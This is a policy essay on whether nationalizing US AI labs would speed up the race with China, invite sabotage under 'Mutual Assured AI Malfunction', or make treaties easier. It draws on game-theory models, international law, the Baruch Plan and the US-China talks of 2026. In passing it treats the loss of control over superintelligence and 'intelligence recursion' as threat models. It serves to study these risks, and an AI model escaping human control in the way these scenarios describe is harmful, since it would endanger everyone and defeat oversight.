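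But by Aschenbrenner's standard, the lead is too short. Seven months is much closer to the two months he considers hopeless than to the two years he considers healthy, and the most favourable line of the table gives only eight months. To get a two-year lead, the United States would have to slow China down a great deal or gain much more than four months from pooling.

Hadshar and Davidson accept that a larger lead should reduce the pressure to race, and that speeding up American work could therefore make the race calmer later. But they are unsure whether a single project would enlarge the lead, because China might copy the merger and carry it out more efficiently. They also doubt that Washington would use any lead it had to slow down, since a government that had justified the merger by the need to beat China would find it politically harder to stop at the crucial moment. They call the overall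 effect unclear, but their best guess is that American centralization would intensify the race with China.

That guess is only as reliable as the judgement behind it, and it comes from a self-described rough research note. But the note's political point is persuasive. The case for a secure lead depends on officials first persuading Congress to pay for a race and then choosing to slow down in the middle of it.

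### The number of racers and what they know

A takeover that merged the American labs would also leave fewer competitors. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of how the number of competitors might affect safety. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and picks a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

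Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. At *e* = 0 it does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Skill mostly decides the race when *μ* is large, but a team can win by cutting corners when *μ* is small.

If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each one chooses a safety level of *s* = *μ*/(*en*), or full safety if that is 1 or more. Below full safety, the probability of disaster is 1 − *μ*/(*en*), which rises with the number of teams (*n*) and their enmity (*e*). A team with many rivals will probably lose anyway, so it gives up less by making its own AI riskier.

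Information usually makes things worse. A team that knows it is weak has reason to gamble. If everyone's capability is public, the strongest team cuts its precautions when the runner-up is close behind. With *μ* = 2 and *e* = 1, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
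| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more danger, but extra competitors can make a disaster slightly less likely when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams gamble, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging groups to merge, which seems to favour a takeover. But a merger under state control could also increase enmity. For example, if three American labs and one Chinese lab became two national projects while enmity rose from 0.4 to 0.8, the probability of disaster in their model would stay at 37.5%, assuming that *μ* is 1 and no team knows its own or any other team's capability. Halving the number of teams would offset the doubling of enmity. If one counts dozens of Chinese developers instead of one, merging three American labs barely changes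 the number of teams unless Beijing merges its own developers.

The effect of secrecy is also uncertain. If a state stopped publishing test results, its rival would know less, which is usually safer in the model, but in practice the rival might respond by sending more spies. The model also assumes that all teams are equally hostile to one another and, more importantly, that no team can decide against building the AI.

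### Whether China would rather hold back

Many people who expect a race think of it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. In the tables below, the first number in each cell is the value of the outcome to the United States and the second is its value to China.

A prisoner's dilemma:

| | China holds back | China races |
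|---|---|---|
| US holds back | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| US races | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

If the United States holds back, China gets 5 by racing and 4 by holding back. If the United States races, China gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. Each country should therefore race whatever the other does, even if it is certain that the other is holding back.

In a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt, racing alone is worth less than joint restraint. Changing the 5 to a 3 is enough:

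| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US holds back | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| US races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Each side now wants to do whatever the other does. Joint restraint and joint racing are both stable, since neither side can gain by changing course alone. Both sides prefer joint restraint, but the fear of being the only one to hold back keeps them from it.

Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, and that the usual reasons for racing are reasons against it. Advocates of racing assume that the first superintelligence would overpower every rival, including states with nuclear weapons. If so, rivals would have good reason to risk war to stop it. An AI that could defeat any army would also be the most dangerous kind to lose control of, and its abilities would probably have to grow so fast that its makers had little time to learn how to control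 it. The few people in charge of it could also overpower their own country. Someone who thinks superintelligence would be much less powerful can reject these conclusions, but then has less reason to race.

Aschenbrenner accepts most of these dangers and still wants to race. He thinks an agreement would not last, because if a few months' lead could be decisive, each side would be too tempted to break it in secret and too afraid that the other would. He therefore thinks that racing while the other side holds back is worth more than joint restraint, at least to a careful American government, whereas Katzke and Futerman think it is worth less, even to the winner.

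Whether a takeover would speed up the race may depend on how dangerous each government thinks the technology is. Suppose a leader values a safe victory at 5 and a disaster at 0. If he thinks a lone racer has a 40% chance of disaster, racing alone is worth 3 to him and he faces a trust dilemma. If he thinks the chance is 10%, racing alone is worth 4.5, which is more than joint restraint, and he faces a prisoner's dilemma. A takeover could push an American president toward the prisoner's dilemma, because a project with better security and more safety staff would seem less likely to end in disaster.

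Even in a trust dilemma, a government needs some confidence that the other side will hold back before it does so itself. Let *p* be the probability that the other side holds back. With the payoffs above, the expected payoff is 4*p* from restraint and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2, from racing. Restraint is therefore at least as good as racing only if *p* is two-thirds or more.

In the earlier example of belief revision, Chinese officials began with a probability of 0.7 that the United States was not seeking a decisive advantage. Suppose they expect the United States to race if it is seeking one and to hold back otherwise. Before the takeover, holding back is worth 2.8 to them and racing 2.7, so they narrowly prefer to hold back. The takeover lowers the probability to about 0.44. Holding back is then worth 1.75 and racing about 2.44, so they race. If the United States then offers inspections,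 the probability returns to 0.7 and the officials again prefer to hold back.

The margin is small and may be overstated. An American government with no wish to dominate anyone might still race because it feared China. If one in ten such governments did so, *p* would start at only 0.63, and China would race even without a takeover.

Katzke and Futerman would reply that these payoffs make racing look too attractive. On the reading of their table that fits their text, they give joint restraint a value of 10, racing alone 2, joint racing 1 and restraint alone 0. With those values, China would do better to hold back as long as the chance of American restraint was above one in nine, so a fall in that chance from 0.7 to 0.44 would not change its choice. This is why they think checks on an agreement could work even if they were far from perfect.

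But they also show how a government that cared only about its own survival could decide to race. In their example, the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control of it, and that holding back carries a 20% risk that China will go ahead, which it considers equally bad. It therefore races, and would stop only if its estimate for China fell below 10%. Taking over the American labs would not give Washington any new information about the Chinese ones.

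## Whether a takeover would make sabotage or attack more likely

A Chinese government that could not keep up with an American project, and did not trust Washington to hold back, might try to stop the project. Political scientists call this a preventive attack, in which a state uses force or other means, such as hacking, to weaken a rival before an expected threat has fully arrived. Mueller notes in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that the targets could be data centres, chip factories, power supplies, the models themselves or the people who build them.

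### Mutual sabotage

The best-known theory of why a takeover might make sabotage or attack more likely comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, a research organization; Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They expect great powers to disable any project that threatens to give a rival a decisive advantage. Other governments would have a reason to intervene either way: if the rival kept control of its superintelligence, it could dominate every other country, and if it lost control, the AI could endanger them all. They would also have the means, because frontier AI depends on enormous data centres that are hard to hide and easy to damage.

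*Superintelligence Strategy* calls the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name alludes to mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could start a nuclear war and expect to survive. But nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM relies on the threat of disabling a project before it succeeds. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

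Hendrycks and colleagues predict that rivals would begin with espionage. If rivals disliked what they found, they might move to covert sabotage, then open cyberattacks, and finally physical strikes on data centres, which could lead to a wider war. Each step should serve as a warning to the other side to stop or negotiate before the next. Hendrycks and colleagues do not call for attacks. To make the stand-off safer, they want governments to discuss these steps in advance, build data centres far from cities and let rivals check what the data centres are doing.

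They oppose a Manhattan Project for AI for the same reason. In their view, its supporters assume that China would accept permanent inferiority, or the risk of an American accident, when it could act to prevent both. China would also notice a huge government complex and have little doubt about its purpose. However, this argument applies to any bid for superintelligence. A private lab could provoke the same response, while a government that took over the labs to slow them down might not.

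*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses game theory to explain why a rival might feel unable to wait. In a nuclear stand-off, a country that waits is fairly safe because it could still retaliate if the other side struck first. The paper assumes that the first country with AGI would dominate in every field, so the loser could not retaliate and would be no safer for waiting. Fearon, who thinks nuclear deterrence would survive AGI, would reject that assumption.

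### What state control adds

A takeover that merged the American labs would leave an attacker with fewer targets to disable. At present, an attack that disabled one lab would leave the others running. Mueller thinks the size and diversity of the American AI sector make it difficult to attack effectively. A merger would reduce that protection, though a change of ownership alone would not.

State control could also make the work look more threatening. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that appears harmless. Training a model to sell to offices appears fairly harmless, but the same training run would look less so if a defence ministry had ordered it. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) notes that Cold War planners listed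 airfields and missile silos as targets, and suggests that data centres that train and run military AI could plausibly become targets too.

Chinese leaders may also be less afraid of American AI while companies control it. Mueller suggests they might doubt that Washington could control and use AGI that a private lab developed. A takeover would remove much of that doubt.

Tighter government security would protect the labs from saboteurs as well as spies. A government could also pay for spare capacity, which companies may refuse to do because it makes them less efficient. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on threats of missile attack alone, which they consider dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja similarly advise against hardening projects in ways that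 would look like a drastic escalation. A rival that could no longer slow the project covertly might give up, or it might consider a more violent attack.

An attack on a government facility would plainly be an attack on the state. A president could treat the hacking of a company as a crime, but would find it harder to do so with a national project. The attacker would therefore have more reason to expect retaliation.

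A simple calculation shows how these effects could offset each other. Suppose an attack succeeds with probability *p*, success is worth *V* to the attacker, and serious retaliation, which has probability *r*, would do the attacker harm worth *D*. If the attack itself takes no resources, the attacker expects to gain only when *pV* is greater than *rD*. Deterrence therefore requires a retaliation probability of at least *pV*/*D*. The numbers below are invented, with *D* set at 30.

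| Situation | Chance of success | Value of success | Chance of retaliation needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate private labs | 20% | 10 | 7% |
| Merged state project | 50% | 10 | 17% |
| The same, and the rival sees a bid for dominance | 50% | 20 | 33% |
| The same, with much better security | 20% | 20 | 13% |

If the rival puts the chance of retaliation at 10% for an attack on private labs and 25% for an attack on a state project, it attacks only in the third situation. That situation might well come first, because the rival would hear of the merger on the day Washington announced it, but vetting the staff and securing the networks could take months or years.

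To deter an attack, retaliation would also have to hurt the attacker more than losing its own AI labs would. Mueller points out that a state losing the race might gladly give up its own weaker AI sector to destroy its rival's stronger one.

### What the law says

The United Nations Charter forbids states from threatening or using force against each other. It preserves their right to defend themselves "if an armed attack occurs", but training a dangerous model is not an armed attack. Many lawyers accept that a state may strike first when an attack is imminent. Mueller agrees that such a war may be legal, but says a merely preventive one usually is not. In 1981 Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor that it believed would be used to make weapons. The UN Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the raid as a violation of the Charter.

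A missile strike on a data centre to stop a training run would therefore almost certainly be illegal. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that pursuing total dominance through superintelligence could count as an act of war, which would make sabotage a form of self-defence. They expect opinion to shift towards this view as officials come to understand the danger, but the present wording of the UN Charter gives the argument little support. The Charter also forbids threats of force, which is awkward for a theory of deterrence.

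Ownership of a data centre makes almost no difference to the legal status of a physical attack on it. A missile strike on a data centre in Virginia violates American territory whether a company or the government owns the building. Ownership might matter more for a cyberattack that ruined a training run without physical damage. Governments disagree about whether that would be a use of force, and the target country would have a stronger complaint if its government owned the computers.

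Once a war has begun, a building is a military objective under the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action and its destruction would offer a definite military advantage. China has joined the protocol. The United States has not, but it uses a similar, somewhat broader definition. The protocol's definition does not depend on ownership, so a private arms factory can be a lawful target, while a state museum normally is not.

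A private data centre that runs a model for military targeting could already be a lawful target in a war, while a nationalized lab that only designed medicines would probably not be. The legal definition of a military objective covers a site's intended future use, so a site could qualify while it was still training a model for the armed forces. The attacker would also have to consider civilian harm, including to any hospitals that relied on the same servers. A takeover might protect some data centres if the government moved all military work to separate sites.

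### Whether threats of sabotage would work

For Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) to keep the peace, rivals must be able to see how far a project has progressed, roughly agree on what would be intolerable, act in time and avoid a wider war. Critics have questioned whether each of these conditions would hold.

Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, doubts that states can see each other's progress well enough for deterrence to work. They might attack a project that was failing or miss a sudden breakthrough. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that this is dangerous but reply that any race to superintelligence would have the same problem. That is a fair defence of their proposals, but it does not show that deterrence would work, because a state that cannot tell when to carry out its threat will have trouble convincing others that it will.

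The main proposed red line is an "intelligence recursion", in which AIs develop the next generation of AI without human help. Labs are approaching this gradually, and Rendall and colleagues think the early stages may already be visible in how much AI engineering now depends on coding agents. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence does not need a precise line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. But everyone would notice a power grid failure, whereas a lab could hand its last research tasks to AI without any outsider knowing. Rivals might therefore treat something visible, such as a government takeover, as the red line, even though it would be weak evidence that a recursion had begun.

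Timing is also a difficulty. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of superintelligence, argues that a recursion could take only days or weeks, too little time for a rival to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put it at months to years. Wildeford and Delaney (2025), in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that either country could gain a decisive advantage, because their AI programmes are only months apart. The reply is that a recursion could turn a small lead into an overwhelming one. It would have to be fast enough to do that and slow enough for a foreign government to notice, debate and act, which is possible but only within a fairly narrow range of speeds.

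Even a believable threat might not persuade a country to stop. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND observe that a state loses its project whether it halts the work itself or a rival sabotages it. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that threats could still push the state towards safer methods and force it to spend money on protection. In the same essay, they concede that a country with a weak AI sector, such as Russia, might prefer war if it could neither disrupt nor steal a rival's best models. They do not appear to have published a revision of the theory in 2026.

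Opinions differ most about the risk of war. Rendall and colleagues expect many leaders to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they see evidence of it. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and they think a state would be most likely to take such a risk if its rival's AIs were visibly improving themselves very quickly. Katzke and Futerman add that an attacker might believe a limited strike would not escalate. Mueller suggests that China might instead let the Americans do the expensive work first, then copy the results and try to use them better, in which case sabotage would be counterproductive.

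Some critics would rather reduce the motive for an attack, or its effect, than threaten to attack. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also argues for an AI sector that can survive attacks. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) finds that the United States would struggle to reassure a rival that was certain of American hostility, but might reassure a worried one enough to prevent an attack. A newly nationalized project would need to keep Beijing from becoming certain of American hostility.

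### Whether private labs are the greater danger

Private labs with unclear government ties may be more dangerous than state-run ones, because nobody knows how the government would respond to an attack on them. Chinese hackers who ruin a training run at an American company, for example, may expect Washington to treat this as industrial sabotage and respond with indictments and sanctions. But if the NSA was depending on that model, American officials might treat the same act as an attack on their intelligence services in the middle of a crisis. If the government had owned the lab, the hackers would have known better what they were risking and might have left it alone.

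According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), the lack of a clear American posture on theft, sabotage and coercion against the AI sector is a significant gap. The paper proposes a detailed, mostly secret plan for officials and a short public statement that is deliberately less specific. Neither would require a takeover. The United States could announce that it would treat a serious attack on any of several named companies as an attack on the country.

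Uncertainty can also protect the labs. Mueller notes that an opponent can safely go right up to a precise red line, whereas a vaguer threat might keep it further away. A cautious government would probably avoid targeting a private lab if it could not judge how important the lab was to the NSA. A reckless government, or one whose hackers acted without permission, would be more likely to start a crisis by mistake.

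Nationalization would do least to clarify the attacks that are easiest to hide. If a training run failed for no obvious reason, the government might own the damaged computers and still not know whether the cause was sabotage by China or Russia, or a faulty cooling system. Ownership would also hardly affect how Washington understood a missile strike on American soil. It would most clearly help in cases between these two, such as a damaging cyberattack that investigators could trace to a foreign state.

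## Whether state-run developers make treaties easier

Both governments might prefer an agreement to limit AI to a stand-off that depends on threats of sabotage. The treaty claim, that state-run developers would make such an agreement easier, rests on four premises:

1. Treaties bind states. A company cannot join one, and it has no duties under one until its government passes a law or gives it an order.
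2. A state that runs its labs can order them to comply on the day a treaty takes effect.
3. If each country has one project instead of several competing labs, fewer people are in a position to break the rules.
4. A company that the state has absorbed can no longer lobby legislators to reject the treaty.

### Who can block an agreement

In *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988), the political scientist Robert Putnam explained why lobbying matters so much. In his account, a negotiator plays two games at once, bargaining with foreign governments over a text and finding one that the people whose approval she needs at home will ratify. Putnam calls the set of agreements that would be ratified at home the "win-set". Two governments can agree only if their win-sets overlap, so larger win-sets make agreement more likely.

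The US Constitution requires two-thirds of the senators present to approve a treaty, so AI companies that opposed one would need to persuade at most 34 senators to block it. A president can avoid the Senate by making an executive agreement, but the next president can also drop it without the Senate's approval.

Suppose the United States and China are negotiating a cap on the compute anyone may use to train a model, measured in multiples of today's largest training run (the numbers here are invented). China has fewer chips and will accept no cap above 6, because only the United States could make use of a higher one. Lobbying by AI companies has persuaded the US Senate to reject any cap below 10, so no agreement is possible. If the lobbying stopped and the Senate were willing to accept a cap as low as 4, both countries could accept any cap from 4 to 6.

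But Putnam points out that a negotiator with more freedom at home is in a weaker position abroad. If the Senate's limit were 5.5, the American negotiator could truthfully say that the Senate would reject anything lower, and China would have to settle for something between 5.5 and 6. If the limit is 4, China can hold out for 4. A takeover could thus make a treaty more likely but worse for the United States.

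Government laboratories can lobby against treaties, as private companies do. In 1978 President Carter wanted a complete ban on nuclear tests. The directors of Los Alamos and Livermore, the two government-owned laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, met him and argued for continued testing. One of them, Harold Agnew, later claimed that they had changed Carter's mind. He may have exaggerated, since the military chiefs also opposed the ban, but the United States did not sign one until 1996, and the Senate rejected it in 1999. If the agency running a national AI project persuaded senators to reject any strict cap, nationalization would only have replaced one lobby with another. The new lobby might be more persuasive, because its directors would have secret information that senators could not check, and nobody could accuse them of seeking profit.

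It is also unclear how hard the private labs would fight a treaty. The Cairo Review reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, has suggested an international body for AI that might include China, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites. According to Finke, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind said at the 2026 World Economic Forum that they favoured a slower pace but worried about whether an international agreement was feasible. Such statements are easy to make, and a company could sincerely support a treaty in general while lobbying against the clause that would stop its own next model.

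### How a treaty reaches private companies

The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention bans the production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. It covers thousands of private chemical plants without requiring governments to nationalize them. Each member state must make the banned acts a crime for everyone on its territory and for its citizens abroad. Companies that make or use certain chemicals above set quantities report this to their government, which passes the information to an international organization in The Hague that sends inspectors to some of the plants. If a company refuses to cooperate and its government does nothing about it, the government is in breach of the convention.

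The private companies even helped get the treaty through the Senate. The main trade association of American chemical manufacturers advised the negotiators on inspections and campaigned for ratification, partly because the treaty restricts trade with countries that stay out. The Senate approved it 74 to 26 in April 1997. The strongest opponents were conservative senators and former defence officials who expected other countries to cheat.

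AI companies would have much more to lose than chemical manufacturers, which did not make their money from nerve gas. A frontier lab's largest training run produces its next main product. The chemical treaty also took effect slowly in the United States, where Congress did not pass the law applying it to companies until October 1998. Inspectors first visited American commercial plants in 2000, three years after the treaty came into force. A similar delay would make an AI treaty almost useless, since labs would train several generations of models in the meantime. However, Congress could avoid the delay by passing the law before the president ratified the treaty.

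Governments have committed the worst violations of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Syria joined in 2013, and investigators from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons later found that its air force had continued to drop chemical weapons. The Soviet Union violated the Biological Weapons Convention through Biopreparat, a state body that posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise.

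Putnam distinguishes between a state that breaks an agreement because it wants to and one that does so because someone at home prevents it from keeping its word, which he calls involuntary defection. A state takeover of AI developers helps prevent involuntary defection, but it does nothing to stop a government that decides to cheat, and it gives that government a lab that will find it hard to refuse to help.

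Suppose each of three private labs has a 5% chance of breaking a treaty in a given year, and the government has a 3% chance of persuading one of them to join a secret project. If these risks are independent, the chance of at least one breach is about 17%. A single state project with its own 5% chance of an unauthorized breach is safer only if the chance that the government orders a breach is below about 12%. People who trust their government will readily believe this of their own country but doubt it of a rival.

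### Owning, licensing and halting

Most proposed treaties depend mainly on governments being able to stop a training run, which they can do without owning the developer. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes how regulation of private labs might develop. At first, companies would notify the government before a large training run. Later they would submit a risk assessment, and eventually they would need approval in advance, as they already do for rocket launches. Auditors would check what data centres were doing, and regulators would halt runs that broke the rules. A company that refused to take part could lose the right to accumulate advanced chips. Belfield thinks such rules could focus on five to ten very large companies. An international agency would then check each country's system, and countries without an approved one could not import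 the best chips.

| What the government has | What it could promise another country | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary access to new models | To pass on some of what the labs show it | A lab stops cooperating |
| Licensing | That no lab may start a run above the cap without approval | A lab hides a run, or wins in court |
| Power to halt training | That it will stop any run it finds above the cap | Officials find out too late |
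| Ownership | All of these, and to use the labs for joint work | The government has its own reasons to cheat |

A government that could require licenses and halt training could make nearly all the same promises about a cap as one that owned the developers. Ownership would save some time, because an official could give an order without first going to court. It would also simplify inspection, because a government does not need a warrant to enter its own building. The American law on chemical inspections had to provide for search warrants in case a company refused entry.

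State ownership would matter more for a treaty that required labs to do something new. The power to prohibit activities would not be enough if the two countries wanted to merge their projects or move half of their compute to safety research.

In late 2026 the US government had neither a licensing system nor a general power to halt training, so it could not have been sure of honoring a cap it promised China. Congress could fix this with a statute such as the one Senator Sanders has proposed, and some lab leaders have asked that the government be able to block training.

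### The Baruch Plan

State control of developers does not guarantee a treaty. In 1946 the United States and the Soviet Union tried and failed to agree on control of the atomic bomb, even though both bomb programmes were run by governments. The US Army ran the American programme until a new government commission took over at the end of the year, and Lavrentiy Beria, the former head of Stalin's secret police, oversaw the Soviet one.

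On 14 June 1946 Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had chosen as his negotiator, presented the American offer to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. An international authority would own or manage all dangerous nuclear work, starting with uranium mining, and would license and inspect the rest. Countries that broke the rules would face punishment, and the permanent members of the Security Council could not use their veto to protect themselves. Once this system was working, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of the ones it had and give the authority what it knew about making them.

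Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. All countries would first ban the bomb and destroy their stocks within three months of the ban taking effect. Each country would punish offenders under its own laws. Governments would work out the international controls separately, and the veto would stay.

The main dispute was therefore about when the American monopoly would end. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to admit inspectors and give up its own programme while the Americans still had bombs. Gromyko's would have required the Americans to destroy their bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building any. Neither government stopped its nuclear work during the talks. The United States exploded two bombs at Bikini Atoll in July, and Soviet physicists started their first reactor in Moscow on 25 December. On 30 December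 the commission approved a report based on the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan could not work without Soviet consent, and it never took effect. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

These problems came from rivalry rather than from state control. If a private company had owned the American bomb factories, Stalin would still have wanted a bomb, Truman would still have feared a secret Soviet programme, and they would still have argued about who should make the first concession.

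State control of atomic energy created some smaller obstacles to a treaty. In August 1946, Truman signed a law that made atomic energy a government monopoly and barred the exchange of information with other nations about its industrial uses until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. The law also made it a crime to share much of the knowledge that the United States was offering to share with the world that same summer. Even Britain, which had helped to build the bomb, lost access to American work.

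Later treaties support the view that rivalry mattered more than state control. The superpowers agreed to limit missile defences in 1972 and to cut their long-range nuclear weapons in 1991. Both governments controlled their nuclear programmes then, as they had in 1946, so state control cannot explain why the later talks succeeded and the first ones failed. By 1972 each side had enough weapons to deter the other and satellites that could count missiles. The United States and China are closer in AI than the superpowers were in nuclear weapons in 1946, since Chinese models are months behind and China already has its own AI industry. But a cap that preserved even a seven-month American lead would give Beijing much the same complaint that Gromyko had.

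### How state control could get in the way

A government that has taken over its AI labs would be negotiating limits on its own property. When a regulator limits a private company's training runs, shareholders bear most of the immediate cost. If the state owns the lab, the same limit deprives its armed forces and intelligence agencies of capabilities they were counting on, and perhaps the treasury of revenue. Putnam notes that a negotiator may block a deal that voters would have accepted because she dislikes it herself. That is more likely when her own government has to give something up. But the armed forces already depend on some private models, so part of this conflict of interest exists without a takeover.

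Nationalization would probably increase secrecy too. Companies hide their methods from competitors, but they have to tell customers what their models can do. A state project could classify that information as well. A treaty partner would then know less about the models, and senators would have to vote on limits to a technology that few of them had seen. A civilian agency could choose to publish its work, as NASA does, but a project started for national security reasons might not.

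Independent dissent would also become harder. In July 1945 Leo Szilard and about 70 other Manhattan Project scientists signed a petition urging Truman not to use the bomb on Japan unless it had refused detailed peace terms. They sent it through official channels, but it did not reach Truman before the bombing of Hiroshima, and the government kept it secret for years. A worried employee of a private AI lab can resign and speak to a newspaper or a senator, at some risk to her career. In a classified project, she could go to prison for describing what she saw. This matters for treaties because legislators who hear only from the project's managers have less reason to want limits. A foreign government is also more likely to believe a warning from someone who does not work for its rival.

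### The US-China talks of 2026

The United States and China began to discuss AI safety seriously in 2026, while the American labs were still private. Before President Xi's visit to Washington in September, economic officials met in New York and discussed sharing information about AI risks and warning each other of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*.

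The visit produced two agreements, one setting up a regular dialogue on risks and benefits and the other a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' official texts, which are nearly identical and don't limit what anyone may train. The White House used Trump's preferred term, "Super Intelligence", and said that the next exchange would occur "by November", while the Chinese State Council wrote "AI" and "in November".

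Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, it was still unclear who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

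Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. In the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said that the countries should work together against AI safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The account does not mention military AI or the incident channel. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the talks included this agreement. *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, on the Czech site Centrum.cz, asks whether a commander would have to approve each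 strike or only the operation as a whole. It also notes that President Biden and Xi made a narrower promise in November 2024, to keep decisions about nuclear weapons in human hands.

On 20 November, Trump announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details of their content or when the two sides would negotiate them. The presidents expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

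Private ownership did not prevent the two governments from talking, or from agreeing on things that officials can do themselves, such as answering a telephone. It also does not explain why the results were so vague, since the least documented promise concerns the armed forces, which both governments already control completely.

The companies do not seem to have been the main obstacle on the American side either. In September Trump had been reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, and at the summit in Shenzhen he rejected "any form of globalist regulation". He would have had the same doubts if the government had owned the labs. The companies may have lobbied privately, though, and the talks were a weak test of whether they would obstruct a treaty, since neither government publicly proposed a cap on training.

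The incident channel depends most on the labs, because Washington can warn Beijing only about accidents it knows about, and a private lab might report one late to protect its reputation. A state-owned lab would probably tell the government sooner, but the government might then keep quiet. A reactor at the state-run Chernobyl nuclear plant exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet Union did not announce the accident until 28 April, after Swedish monitors had detected the radiation. Governments adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents that September. A law requiring private labs to report serious incidents quickly would give Washington much of the same information without a takeover.

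The US government was still relying on voluntary promises from AI companies. On 3 December officials met the companies that had signed the White House accord and set deadlines for some of their commitments. The companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of December and to have minimum standards for internal controls by the end of January, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). American negotiators could tell China about these promises but could not guarantee that the companies would keep them.

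### What an agreement would have to settle

A treaty would need to specify both what it limits and when the limits end. Finke examines the second question for a hypothetical cap on training compute signed by China and the members of NATO. Such a cap would slow AI progress but not stop it, because better data and algorithms would keep improving models. The signatories would eventually want to raise the cap, and they would have to agree on how to tell whether doing so was safe.

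Earlier treaties offer little guidance on when an agreement should end. Finke looked at agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate and the ozone layer, and found none with specific criteria for ending once its purpose had been achieved. They mostly describe how a member can leave. The United States left the 1972 treaty on missile defences in 2002, and North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, although many members do not accept that withdrawal as valid.

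Each way of deciding when to raise the cap has a weakness:

- A fixed date is easy to check, but it may arrive before AI is any safer, and labs could spend the last year preparing to race.
- Approval by a council of experts would follow the danger more closely. However, governments may not want outsiders to make such an important decision for them.
- The members could wait for a period without serious AI accidents. Someone who wanted to keep the cap could cause an accident on purpose, and a good record with weaker models would not prove that stronger ones were safe.
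- They could wait until they had set up a joint international project to develop AI carefully. That would require more cooperation than governments may ever have managed, and any country whose participation was essential could keep the cap in place by staying out.

Finke recommends a first term of five years, during which a new organization would propose conditions for raising the cap, which the members would need to accept. If they could not agree by the end of the term, they could extend the treaty for two years or let it end. A member could leave earlier because of extraordinary events by giving four months' notice, about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken. That is fairly short, as only about 28% of a sample of 86 international agreements had notice periods of four months or less.

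State ownership would make some of these terms harder to rely on. A government that owned its lab could order it to prepare for the end of the treaty months before giving notice, while a private lab would have to guess whether its government meant to renew. The government would also employ many of the people best qualified to judge whether AI had become safe enough to raise the cap. Members would therefore have to find experts for the new organization who understood the most advanced models but did not work for any government that wanted to build more advanced ones.

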